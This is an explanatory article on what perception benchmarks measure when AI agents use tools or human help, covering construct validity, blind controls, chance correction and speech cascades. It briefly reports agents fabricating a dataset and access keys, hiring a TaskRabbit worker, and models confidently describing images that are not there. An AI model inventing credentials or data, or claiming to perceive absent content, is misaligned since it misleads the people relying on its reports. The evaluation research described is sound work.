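# What a benchmark measures when AI agents pass it with tools and human help

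## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure perception?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare systems and to support claims about what they can do. In a perception benchmark, a correct answer should require information from an image, a video or a sound, such as how many people stand in a photograph or whether a speaker sounds annoyed. Many of the AI systems that now take these tests can also write and run programs, search the web, pass a picture to other software or pay somebody to look at it. When one of them answers correctly, it may be unclear whether the AI system, other software or a person examined the image, video or sound, or whether any of them did.

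### The dog-counting task

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four AI systems twelve practical tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to play the victim. The evaluators at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests language models for dangerous abilities, wanted to know how close such systems were to acquiring money and computing power, copying themselves and coping with obstacles on their own. One task, "Count dogs in image", gave the system an image file and required it to report the number of dogs. The designers expected it to succeed "by finding and using ML tools or delegating the task to humans" (ML is machine learning), rather than by having the language model look at the picture itself.

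Each of the four systems was an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the prompt, carries out the actions and adds each result to the history that the model reads at the next step. The programs that the model can call are its tools. All four agents could run commands on a Linux machine, and three could also use a text-based browser and hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves. Three agents ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude v1.3, both models from early 2023. The models received only text, so they could not perceive the dogs directly and had only a file's name and whatever a program printed about that file. A native multimodal model takes images or sound directly as input, so the same task would have tested something different in an agent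 built on one.

All four agents failed, but none by miscounting. One refused to fix an invalid command. Another set out to train its own image-recognition model and made up both a dataset and the access keys for OpenAI's service. A third kept rerunning the same broken Python script, and the last got stuck building software from source code. The four zeros were evidence about installing software, though someone who saw only the scores might have taken them as evidence about machine vision.

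The result surprised a reader of the report, who tried the task on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The reader told it that the image was on a server without a graphical display, and ChatGPT wrote a script that downloaded a ready-made vision model. The reader ran the script, passed back only the error messages, and got what the reader called reasonable results. This was one informal trial with no accuracy figure, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works. It does suggest that the tools needed for a solution were available to the model in 2023.

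The evaluators replied that they had never claimed GPT-4 could not do the task. They acknowledged that they had run each agent only once and had seen some agents solve the dog task or come close. But they maintained that being able to solve pieces of a task is often quite different from solving it autonomously from end to end. Earlier versions of their method had let people step in and fix problems that looked trivial. This version did not, so a very small problem could make a nearly finished run fail. The reader still objected that the evaluators had asked whether their own agent definitely does the job, when the important question was whether any agent could ever do it, given a reasonable number of tries and reasonable assistance. The reader also thought combinations of a model and a person deserved study.

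Kinniment and colleagues (2023) write that their results describe the particular agents they built and don't set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying model. Later guidance from METR (2024) goes further and has evaluators separate spurious failures from real ones. When a failure is spurious, evaluators may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They may do the same for any other type of failure they decided during development to patch over. The same agent, stuck on a broken installation, could therefore fail under the 2023 rules and pass under the later ones if the evaluators classed the breakage as spurious.

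The reader described the trial as having no scaffolding, but they ran the script and returned the errors, which a harness would normally do. That help carried no information about the dogs. If the reader had instead looked at the picture and typed in a number, the score would have looked the same but reflected the reader's perception rather than the agent's. The designers' specification allowed this, since it named delegation to humans as a way to succeed. In an earlier test by the same group, an agent had dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

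### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Psychologists were arguing over this kind of problem long before language models existed, because they cannot directly observe most of what they want to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the standard account. It defines a construct as an attribute that testers suppose people have and show in their test performance, such as anxiety or the ability to plan an experiment. Construct validity is how well evidence and argument support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

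Their worked example is an imaginary test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, describing the study is enough to support that figure. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be defended against rival explanations. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students take failure badly. The tester therefore collects more evidence and finds that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with an established anxiety scale (.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results weaken the ambition explanation and give some support to the anxiety one.

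Perception is a construct in this sense. A benchmark records that the system correctly answered "four", and we interpret this as evidence that it saw four dogs. But the system may instead have made a lucky guess, picked up a hint in the wording, used general knowledge about what photographs tend to show, or relied on another program to process the image.

A benchmark is therefore valid only for a particular inference from its scores. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick centred his theory on this point, arguing that validity is a property of what the scores mean, and that the scores depend on who responds and in what setting as well as on the items. So the same thousand pictures may support a claim about vision when a multimodal model responds to them unaided, but not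 when an agent with an internet connection does.

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned the idea into a procedure. Whoever makes a claim from a score writes out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the responses to the claim, and validation means checking whether that argument is complete, coherent and plausible. For a picture benchmark, the argument would have to establish roughly that the scoring is accurate, that fresh items of the same kind would give a similar result, that correct answers depend on what is in the pictures, that the system named in the claim is the one that extracted this information, and that it would do the same elsewhere. Published results usually address the scoring. The dog case depends on which system extracted the information, and that assumption is easy to leave unstated.

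Some theorists reject this way of speaking and hold that validity belongs to the test itself, which is valid if it measures what its makers intended. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people, but Messick allowed scores to describe groups, situations and objects as well, so there is precedent for applying the theory to machines. However, much of the evidence that supports a human test rests on what psychologists already know about humans, and that knowledge does not automatically apply to machines.

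### How a score goes wrong

Messick names two major threats to construct validity and holds that both are at work in every assessment.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make scores too low or too high. Poor readers who know their history score too low on a history exam written in difficult prose, and a musician who has already practised the piece scores too high on a sight-reading test. In a test of perception, a system might be shown a photograph of a dog sled and asked, "Which animals are pulling the sled?" If it has read about sleds, it can answer without the photograph, and its vision score will be too high.

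Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a listening benchmark consists entirely of sentences that actors read aloud in a quiet studio. A system could get every item right and still be unable to tell a sarcastic voice from a sincere one, or to notice a smoke alarm in the background. The score would measure how well the system handles clear studio speech, but saying that the system "understands sound" would overstate the result.

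Messick calls what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue", because it depends on the construct being measured. In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. The same applies to the dog task. If the construct is sight, trouble with software packages is contamination, and the result reflected little else. But Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure resourcefulness, the ability to get round obstacles without help, and the broken installations made the task a reasonable test of that.

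Sometimes one can estimate the amount of contamination, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. At least 16 per cent (.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance then has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then creativity tentatively explains at least 36 per cent (.60²) of that variance, so the true share seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. In principle the same calculation would work for a picture benchmark, given scores from many different AI systems on the benchmark, on a text-only knowledge test and on an independent test of vision. It would also require a definition of seeing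 that excludes knowledge, which not everyone would accept.

They also recommend the much simpler method of watching the person work. This might reveal, for example, that students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions. A low score would then not be good evidence that they are weak at mathematics. A study of a US Navy aptitude test used this method and found that the test drew on two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Messick thought that direct evidence of how people reach their answers might be the most illuminating kind. This evidence is often available for agents, because the harness can log every action. We know only from such logs that the dog-counting agents never got as far as counting.

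### From psychological tests to AI benchmarks

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this body of theory to AI evaluation. It separates three things that announcements of benchmark results tend to merge. A measurement assigns a value, such as 15 of 20 olympiad problems solved. An evaluation interprets that value in context, for example, as proficiency in competition algebra. A claim asserts something further on that basis, perhaps that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

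A claim needs more evidence the further it reaches beyond the measurement. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which cannot. They then ask which of five forms of validity matters most for the claim. Content validity (whether the items cover the relevant cases) and external validity (whether the result holds in other settings) always need checking. Criterion validity matters most when the claim is about something measurable other than what was tested, and construct validity when it is about an abstract ability. Consequential validity covers the effects of using the test, which can be large. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues do not treat all of these as part of construct validity. A test may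 predict something useful even when people disagree about what ability it measures.

Suppose an agent correctly counted the dogs in a few hundred pictures by calling a vision model. The framework sorts the possible claims about that result as follows.

| Claim | What the claim is about | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| This agent, with these tools, can count dogs in photographs | The criterion that the test measured | The pictures cover the relevant cases, and the result holds for new ones |
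| This agent, with these tools, can count pills in a pharmacy's photographs | A different criterion | In addition, success with dogs predicts success with pills |
| The language model can perceive objects | A construct | Scores agree with other tests of the model's vision and do not merely follow, say, its programming skill |

The hypothetical result gives decent support to the claim in the top row and almost none to the one in the bottom row, because a language model that writes good code could get a perfect score without any vision. Salaudeen and colleagues insist that a measurement that fails to support a grand claim may still support a modest one. The modest claim is useful here, since many people would be happy with a reliable dog count however it was produced. Their framework is weakest for the most ambitious claims. Validating a construct requires what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological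 network, an account of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable things. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out such a network explicitly for AI. Until someone does, the claim "this model can see" will remain hard to test properly, even with good data.

### Three questions in the dog case

The argument about the dogs ran together three questions that need separate answers.

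*Does the item need perception?* This one mostly does, because the instruction gives no hint of the number. But the answer is a small whole number and the task used a single image, so an agent that printed "two" without opening the file would have had a fair chance of being right. Running a whole benchmark with the images or sound removed shows how much of the score agents can get without perception.

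In the reader's trial, the downloaded vision model did the perceiving. ChatGPT chose the approach and wrote the code, and the reader passed text back and forth. A multimodal model could have done the whole job alone, and a hired worker could have done the looking for any of these systems. The dog count would be the same in each case, so the score can't show which part of the system perceived the dogs.

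The evaluators made a claim about four agents under fixed conditions, while the reader made one about what some agent could do with reasonable help. They hardly disagreed about the facts, and both claims can be true. The reader's question is probably better for judging danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not give up over a failed installation. Kinniment and colleagues themselves advise considering the most powerful agents that anyone might build from a model. But "reasonable assistance" has no natural limit. Any system can count dogs with enough help, so whoever asks the question has to specify how much help is allowed and whether the helper may look at the picture.

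## Can a benchmark of pictures or sounds be passed without seeing or hearing?

A blind control measures how well a system can score on a whole benchmark with guesses like "two" for the dog photograph. The evaluator runs the test a second time without the images or sounds, keeps the questions and answer options the same, and compares the two scores. If the system is an agent, the evaluator also has to delete the image or sound files from the machine where its tools run.

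This control is needed before asking whether the model, its tools or hired people did the seeing or hearing. If the wording of an item is enough to answer it, a correct answer is not evidence of perception, whether it comes from a native multimodal model, a tool chain or a person the agent paid.

### Answers about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the control on four leading models of the previous year (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) and six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks cover general visual understanding, two of them with video, and the others cover radiology, microscopy and medical exam questions. Each model answered the questions with the images attached and again with the images left out. The instructions stayed the same in the blind run, so they still referred to an image that wasn't there. For each pairing of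 model and benchmark, the researchers calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems with figures, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy, which is its mirage score. MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

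The models seldom pointed out that anything was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked a wider set of models 200 questions about non-existent images, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When given no slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, both with anatomical detail. The researchers found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models gave with and without an image, so a model's own description of a picture is much weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than a log of its actions.

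The most extreme result came from a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model cannot process images, so a high score on this test does not require reading X-rays. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, though, because they presumably had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions beforehand.

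Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks when they told it that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess than in the ordinary blind run. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two. They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the clues in the question when told to guess. When the prompt implies that there is an image, they think it also exploits hidden patterns that link a benchmark's questions to its answers, some of which it may have learned from test items that leaked into its training data. In support of this, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt was enough to raise Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy.

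They made the comparison on only one model and acknowledge that the explanation is an inference. An instruction to guess might instead lead a model to work less on the answer. Whatever the cause, the wording of a blind control affects its result, and telling the model that the image is missing may make a benchmark look harder to pass blind than it is.

### The same control for sound

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio-language models on three benchmarks of speech, music and other sounds in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*. They removed each recording instead of replacing it with silence, because earlier work had found that silence can disturb a model's answers. Without the recordings, the models kept 60–72% of their accuracy. Some questions can be answered from their wording alone, such as one in the MMAU benchmark that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

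The text-only language models underlying the audio models averaged 37.4% on MMAU, while the audio models averaged 44.6% without any audio. Training on sound seems to have made the models better at answering without it, perhaps because they learned patterns common in such questions. The need for sound also varied by topic. Recordings raised scores by 25 to 28 percentage points on speech questions, but by less than three on 1,047 MMAU-Pro questions about non-speech sounds.

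Foo and colleagues then sorted the items by the conditions under which each model got them right. They cut every recording into two to five equal pieces and tested each model on one piece at a time to see whether it needed the whole clip.

| Category | With the full recording | Without it | With one piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-solvable | Right | Right | Not considered |
| Fragment-sufficient | Right | Wrong | Right on at least one piece |
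| Cross-segment | Right | Wrong | Wrong on every piece |
| Audio-harmful | Wrong | Right | Not considered |
| Unsolvable | Wrong | Wrong | Not considered |

Across the benchmarks, 26–40% of items could be solved from text alone, and only 22–30% needed audio (the fragment-sufficient and cross-segment items combined). Just 3.0–4.2% of the items that needed audio required the whole clip, which is about 1% of all items.

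That last figure is probably too low, because one correct answer on any piece removes an item from the cross-segment group. A system that guesses at random on each of five pieces of a four-option item will get at least one right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). A system might also be able to answer some of the "audio-needed" speech items from a transcript, without hearing anything.

### Correcting for chance

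Luck also distorts the headline percentages. On a four-option test, a system that picks at random scores about 25% with or without the sound. Dividing the score without audio by the score with audio counts those lucky points as ability the system kept when the audio was removed.

A simple model of guessing corrects for this. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy is then *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which rearranges to *k* = (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). On MMAU the eight models averaged 68.6% with audio, so *k* = (68.6 − 25) / 75, or 58%. Without audio they averaged 44.6%, so *k* = (44.6 − 25) / 75, or 26%. When we divide the second by the first, the 75 cancels:

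share of above-chance score kept = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (full accuracy − chance) = 19.6 ÷ 43.6 = 45%

The raw ratio is 65%. The correction makes a bigger difference on the other two benchmarks, where the models scored lower and more of their score came from luck.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Raw share kept | Above-chance share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
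| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72.0% | 41.9% |

MMAU-Pro has the highest raw ratio of the three benchmarks, but MMAU has the highest after the correction for chance. The averages also hide large differences between models. DeSTA-2.5 scored 65.2% on MMAU with audio and 28.1% without, so it kept 43% of its raw score but only 8% of its above-chance score. Audio-Flamingo-3 kept 72% of its above-chance score.

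The formula crudely assumes that a system either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options from their wording will guess right half the time, and this counts as partial knowledge under the formula. That is reasonable for a blind control, because ruling out options without listening is also a shortcut.

The figures in *Mirage* need the same correction for guessing. GPT-5.1's 63% on MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, falls to 45%. VQA-RAD, the study's radiology benchmark, consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 80% with the scans and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 62.5%. Asadi and colleagues also stress that in every pairing, blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy gained from images. On a yes/no test this is almost bound to happen, since guessing alone yields 50% and leaves at most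 50 points to gain.

Lucky guesses also affect attempts to clean up a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three systems guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75³), so the rule deletes many sound questions. On what was left of MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The cleaned set is probably slanted towards questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The researchers warn that the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

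Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used a rule that was less likely to remove items because of lucky guesses. They gave five models only the text of 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks and collected eight answers per item from each. They removed an item only if average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This still removed 9,465 items, or 40.7%. Average accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was derived.

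After further filters removed items that were too easy or faulty, the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). Some of that agreement is automatic, because the remaining items were also in the original pool. Even so, it suggests that questions a model can answer without looking distort comparisons between models less than they distort estimates of how well each model can see.

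### Shortcuts that a plain blind run misses

A blind run shows which questions a model can already answer without looking, but not which ones it could learn to answer from regularities in the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure this by training a text-only model on the benchmark itself. They divide the questions into five groups, train the model on the text and correct answers of four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a different group held out each time, so the model is always tested on questions it hasn't trained on. Any improvement over the untrained model comes from patterns that the questions share.

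A text-only Qwen2-7B model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 points on VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of indoor scenes, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", so an agent that always gave that answer would get more than half of them right. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of 42.

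On MMMU, by contrast, training barely changed the text-only model's score, although the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without images mostly by using general knowledge, such as roughly how tall a refrigerator is. Varying the answers would fix a counting test in which "2" is usually right, but it wouldn't fix questions that models can answer from general knowledge.

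Two benchmarks can give similar scores in an ordinary blind run but differ in how much training raises those scores. The untrained model scored 24.2 on MMStar, which its makers curated to require vision, and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Both scores are close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

A model that learns these patterns can appear to have improved at perception. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small video model, on 10,000 questions made from other scenes with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without video rose nearly as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. They then used hand-written rules about predictable answers to remove 54% of the benchmark's questions. The trained model's score fell to 32.0 without video but only to 48.7 with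 it, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

The method gives a lower bound, since a stronger model might find more patterns. It also can't detect shortcuts in the pictures themselves, such as a type of background that always goes with one answer.

### A benchmark that largely withstands the control

A visual benchmark can be hard to pass without seeing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 522 tasks about images and videos that test what people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People got 93.1% right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

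Several features of the design probably make the benchmark harder to pass blind. Answers are free-form, so guessing doesn't earn the 25% expected on four-option multiple-choice questions. People wrote the questions specifically for the benchmark, and three rounds of review kept only 522 of 3,466 drafts. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task blind three times and got 67 tasks right at least once, but only four all three times, which suggests luck much more than knowledge. Many of the lucky passes were on questions with two possible answers. One asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly said no, but explained that the director was too far away, which it couldn't have known. Another question mentioned a muddy channel and rescue workers and asked what had caused the channel, so "a flash flood" was an easy guess.

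The model's blind score was 11.7% for videos and 2.4% for images, so the 6.6% average understates the problem for video. The average may also be too low overall, because the prompt in the blind run told the model not to guess and to say so if it lacked information. In *Mirage*, GPT-5.1 lost accuracy even when the prompt invited it to guess, so an instruction against guessing could well have suppressed more correct answers. Repeating the blind run with the ordinary prompt would measure the effect of that instruction.

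A low blind score shows that a task needs the picture, but the task may also measure more than perception. Guo and colleagues rejected tasks that could be solved with a close-up of the right spot, because they wanted to test inference from what is visible. A model can therefore identify everything in the scene correctly and still fail because it draws the wrong conclusion.

### Did the model ignore the image?

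A high blind score shows that a model can answer without the image, but the model may still have used the image when it had one. A person asked about the colour of a banana in a photograph could answer without looking, but will probably look anyway. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) states the problem formally. An evaluator can compare the response to a question *q* with an image *x*, written M(*x*, *q*), with the response to the question alone, M(∅, *q*), but the response with the image does not by itself show whether the model relied on it.

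This objection limits what we can conclude about the model, but it doesn't fix the benchmark. If a model can answer an item without the image, a correct answer doesn't show whether it looked at the image. Scores are higher on average with images, which suggests that the images contribute to some answers. Finding out whether they contribute to the others requires a different experiment.

Researchers had the same argument about text some years ago. In natural language inference, a system reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first. Classifiers that saw only the second passage did better than chance, so researchers suspected that ordinary models were ignoring the first. Srikanth and Rudinger, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), took items that such a classifier got right and edited the first passage so that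 the correct answer changed. Models that saw both passages could still use the edited one, even when the second contained a strong hint toward the original answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the approach to more tasks and datasets and found that models sometimes do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data. The suspicion therefore has to be checked for each benchmark, and the models in these two studies are old enough that the results are weak evidence about current ones.

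The equivalent for pictures is to keep the question and change the image so that the right answer changes. For example, the question "Which animals are pulling the sled?" can be asked first about a photograph of dogs and then about one of reindeer. A model that answers "dogs" and then "reindeer" has used the picture. If it answers "dogs" both times, it is relying on general knowledge, and its first answer was correct only because the photograph matched it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) offers 3,049 items in which the image and general knowledge give different answers. In similar tests, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that when models got an altered image wrong, they often gave the answer that was correct for the usual version.

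A model might change its answer whenever anything in the picture changes, so a test that relies on changed answers needs a control. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) includes one in a counting task, where it replaces the model's internal data about one image with data from another. In some swaps, the new image has a different correct count. In the control swap, one object has a different colour but the count stays the same. A model that is counting the objects should change its answer only when the count changes.

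The results also depend on which image replaces the right one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the right image with a blank one and with a real but wrong image of the same kind, such as an unrelated scan. Before special training, ten base models gave ungrounded answers to 45–88% of the questions with blank or wrong images. Training eliminated the problem for blank images, and the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind. An evaluator who tests only with blank images could therefore miss these failures.

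These experiments also suggest that a model can take in an image and still answer from the text. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a caption was reworded without changing its meaning, and the picture stayed the same. The probability that a model gave to "nose" from language alone fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and its answer changed from "nose" to "face". The model had apparently taken in the picture, but the wording had outweighed it. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using images that contradict common sense. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the share of items with at least one correct answer by 15–22 points, which the paper takes as a sign that the visual information was available but suppressed. Eight attempts would also help a model that was guessing, so the caption experiment is more convincing.

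Changing the picture tells us less when the agent has tools. If the answer changes from "dogs" to "reindeer", some part of the system must have used the new photograph, but that part could be the language model, an object detector or a hired worker.

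## How does a chain of tools answer questions about images and sound?

A language model that receives only text can answer a question about a photograph or a recording if other programs first turn the file into text or numbers. A tool chain is a sequence of such programs whose outputs the agent combines into an answer. ChatGPT's dog-counting script was a short tool chain. The most common chain for speech is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a language model answers from the transcript.

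### From the file to the answer

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala et al., 2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, includes a 96-second recording of Irene, a 28-year-old woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has affected her speech. She gives the date of her diagnosis and the life expectancy that patients are usually quoted. The question is whether she has already lived longer than that. An agent that can't take sound as input could answer it as follows.

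1. It inspects the file. A standard command reports an audio track of 96 seconds and nothing about the content.
2. It picks a converter. The question concerns what Irene says, so the agent runs a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper.
3. It receives a transcript, in which the date and the number of years are now words.
4. The language model finds the two figures, works out how long ago the diagnosis was and compares the results.
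5. It answers that she has lived longer.

Only the recogniser processed any sound, so if it got the year wrong because of Irene's slurred speech, the language model would probably not detect the error. But the systems that López and colleagues tested most often failed this item by answering "It cannot be determined". The researchers think these systems treated the lack of an explicit comparison in the recording as a lack of information, which is a mistake in reasoning.

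Suppose a photograph shows a dog sled and the question is how many dogs are pulling it. The agent runs an object detector, a program that gives each object it finds in a picture a label, a confidence score and the coordinates of a box around it. The detector returns eight rows labelled "dog". The agent's script drops any row with a confidence below 0.5, which removes one at 0.31 and leaves seven. The coordinates put six boxes in two columns ahead of the sled and the seventh beside the driver, so the agent answers "six".

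The detector found the dogs, but the language model chose the cut-off and used the coordinates to decide which dogs were pulling. Both choices may have been wrong, and the list doesn't have enough information to check them. The dropped row could have been a real dog half hidden behind another, and the dog beside the driver could have been in harness.

Converters can also produce numbers or pictures. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system for scientific research with two tools for sound. One returns measurements such as duration, loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies. The other draws the waveform and a spectrogram, which plots the frequencies in a sound over time. A model that accepts images but not audio can then use these plots to answer questions about the sound. In 36 runs, the agent called the first tool 39 times and the second 17 times.

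*Socratic Models* (2022) connected existing vision, audio and language models by having them exchange text, without further training. On one test of matching videos to descriptions, this raised the share of correct first choices from 40.7% to 44.7%. VisProg, later in 2022, and ViperGPT, in 2023, had a language model answer each question by writing a short program that called vision models. Current agents do much the same, but they can also try a different tool after reading an error message or an odd result.

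### When a transcript is enough

Let *A* be the sound, *T* the transcript and *Y* the correct answer. The mutual information I(*A*;*Y*) is the amount, in bits, by which the sound reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(*A*;*Y*|*T*) is the further reduction that the sound provides to somebody who already has the transcript. A cascade loses nothing that matters when

I(*A*;*Y*|*T*) ≈ 0

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls tasks that meet this condition text-sufficient. Examples are factual questions and sorting news items by topic. Billa also expresses the condition as a difference, the "acoustic surplus":

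I(*A*;*Y*) − I(*T*;*Y*)

The two expressions are equal because the recogniser computes the transcript from the sound alone. The transcript therefore adds no information about the answer beyond what the sound contains, so the sound and transcript together carry I(*A*;*Y*) bits about the answer. Subtracting the bits that the transcript carries about the answer leaves the surplus.

Suppose a speaker says "Great, thanks" sincerely half the time and sarcastically the other half, and the tone always reveals which. The sound removes the one bit of uncertainty about whether the speaker is sarcastic, so I(*A*;*Y*) = 1. The words are the same either way, so I(*T*;*Y*) = 0. The surplus is one bit, and a cascade can do no better than chance. If the question is instead whether the speaker said "thanks" or "sorry", the transcript gives the answer and the surplus is zero.

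As with an audio transcript, a language model can use a caption or a detector's list to answer a question about an image only if that text contains the information needed. Even then, the model may fail to use it.

An agent has an advantage over a fixed cascade because it can read the question before choosing a converter. A transcript alone doesn't preserve a sarcastic tone, but adding pitch measurements might. The table shows what plain conversion usually drops and which tools might recover some of it.

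| What conversion drops | A question that then becomes hard | A tool that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Is she joking? | Pitch and loudness measurements |
| Who is speaking | Which of them agreed to the deadline? | A program that labels speakers |
| Timing | How long did he hesitate? | Timestamps or silence detection |
| Background sound | Was the caller at a railway station? | A sound classifier |
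| Layout of an image | Which column is this figure in? | A text reader that returns coordinates |
| Fine visual detail | Does the crack reach the rim? | A closer crop of the picture |

Converters also make mistakes about the information they are supposed to keep. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a noisy recording of the command "Heat down", which Whisper transcribed as "Feet down". The cascade then predicted the wrong object and action. A native model working directly from speech could often recover the intended command in such cases. In another example, though, the native model replaced "rap" with "rock", and the paper notes that a cascade with a correct transcript can keep the exact word.

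An invented example shows how these losses affect a score. Suppose conversion keeps the needed information in 90% of a benchmark's items. The language model answers 95% of those correctly. On the other 10% it gets 30% right by guessing or from hints in the wording. Its score is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 88.5%

A native model that takes in every recording perfectly but reasons less well could also score 88.5%, so the total does not show which items the chain had the information to answer. A developer could also raise or lower the chain's score considerably by changing the mix of items. If conversion kept the needed information in only half of them, the same chain would score 62.5%.

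### Do speech models use more than the words?

A native multimodal model receives the sound itself, so it should do better than a cascade when the voice matters. To test this, Billa compared four native models from 2024 and 2025 (Ultravox v0.6, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with five cascades that used Whisper.

Such comparisons can easily mislead because a speech model contains a language model. Qwen2-Audio, for example, contains Qwen2-7B. If an evaluator compares it with a cascade that uses the newer Qwen2.5-7B, their answers may differ because only one answers from the sound itself, or because their language models reason differently. Billa therefore built a matched cascade for each of the three open models, joining Whisper to that model's own language model. Gemini is available only through an interface that hides its parts, so Billa compared it with a strong cascade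 based on Qwen2.5-7B.

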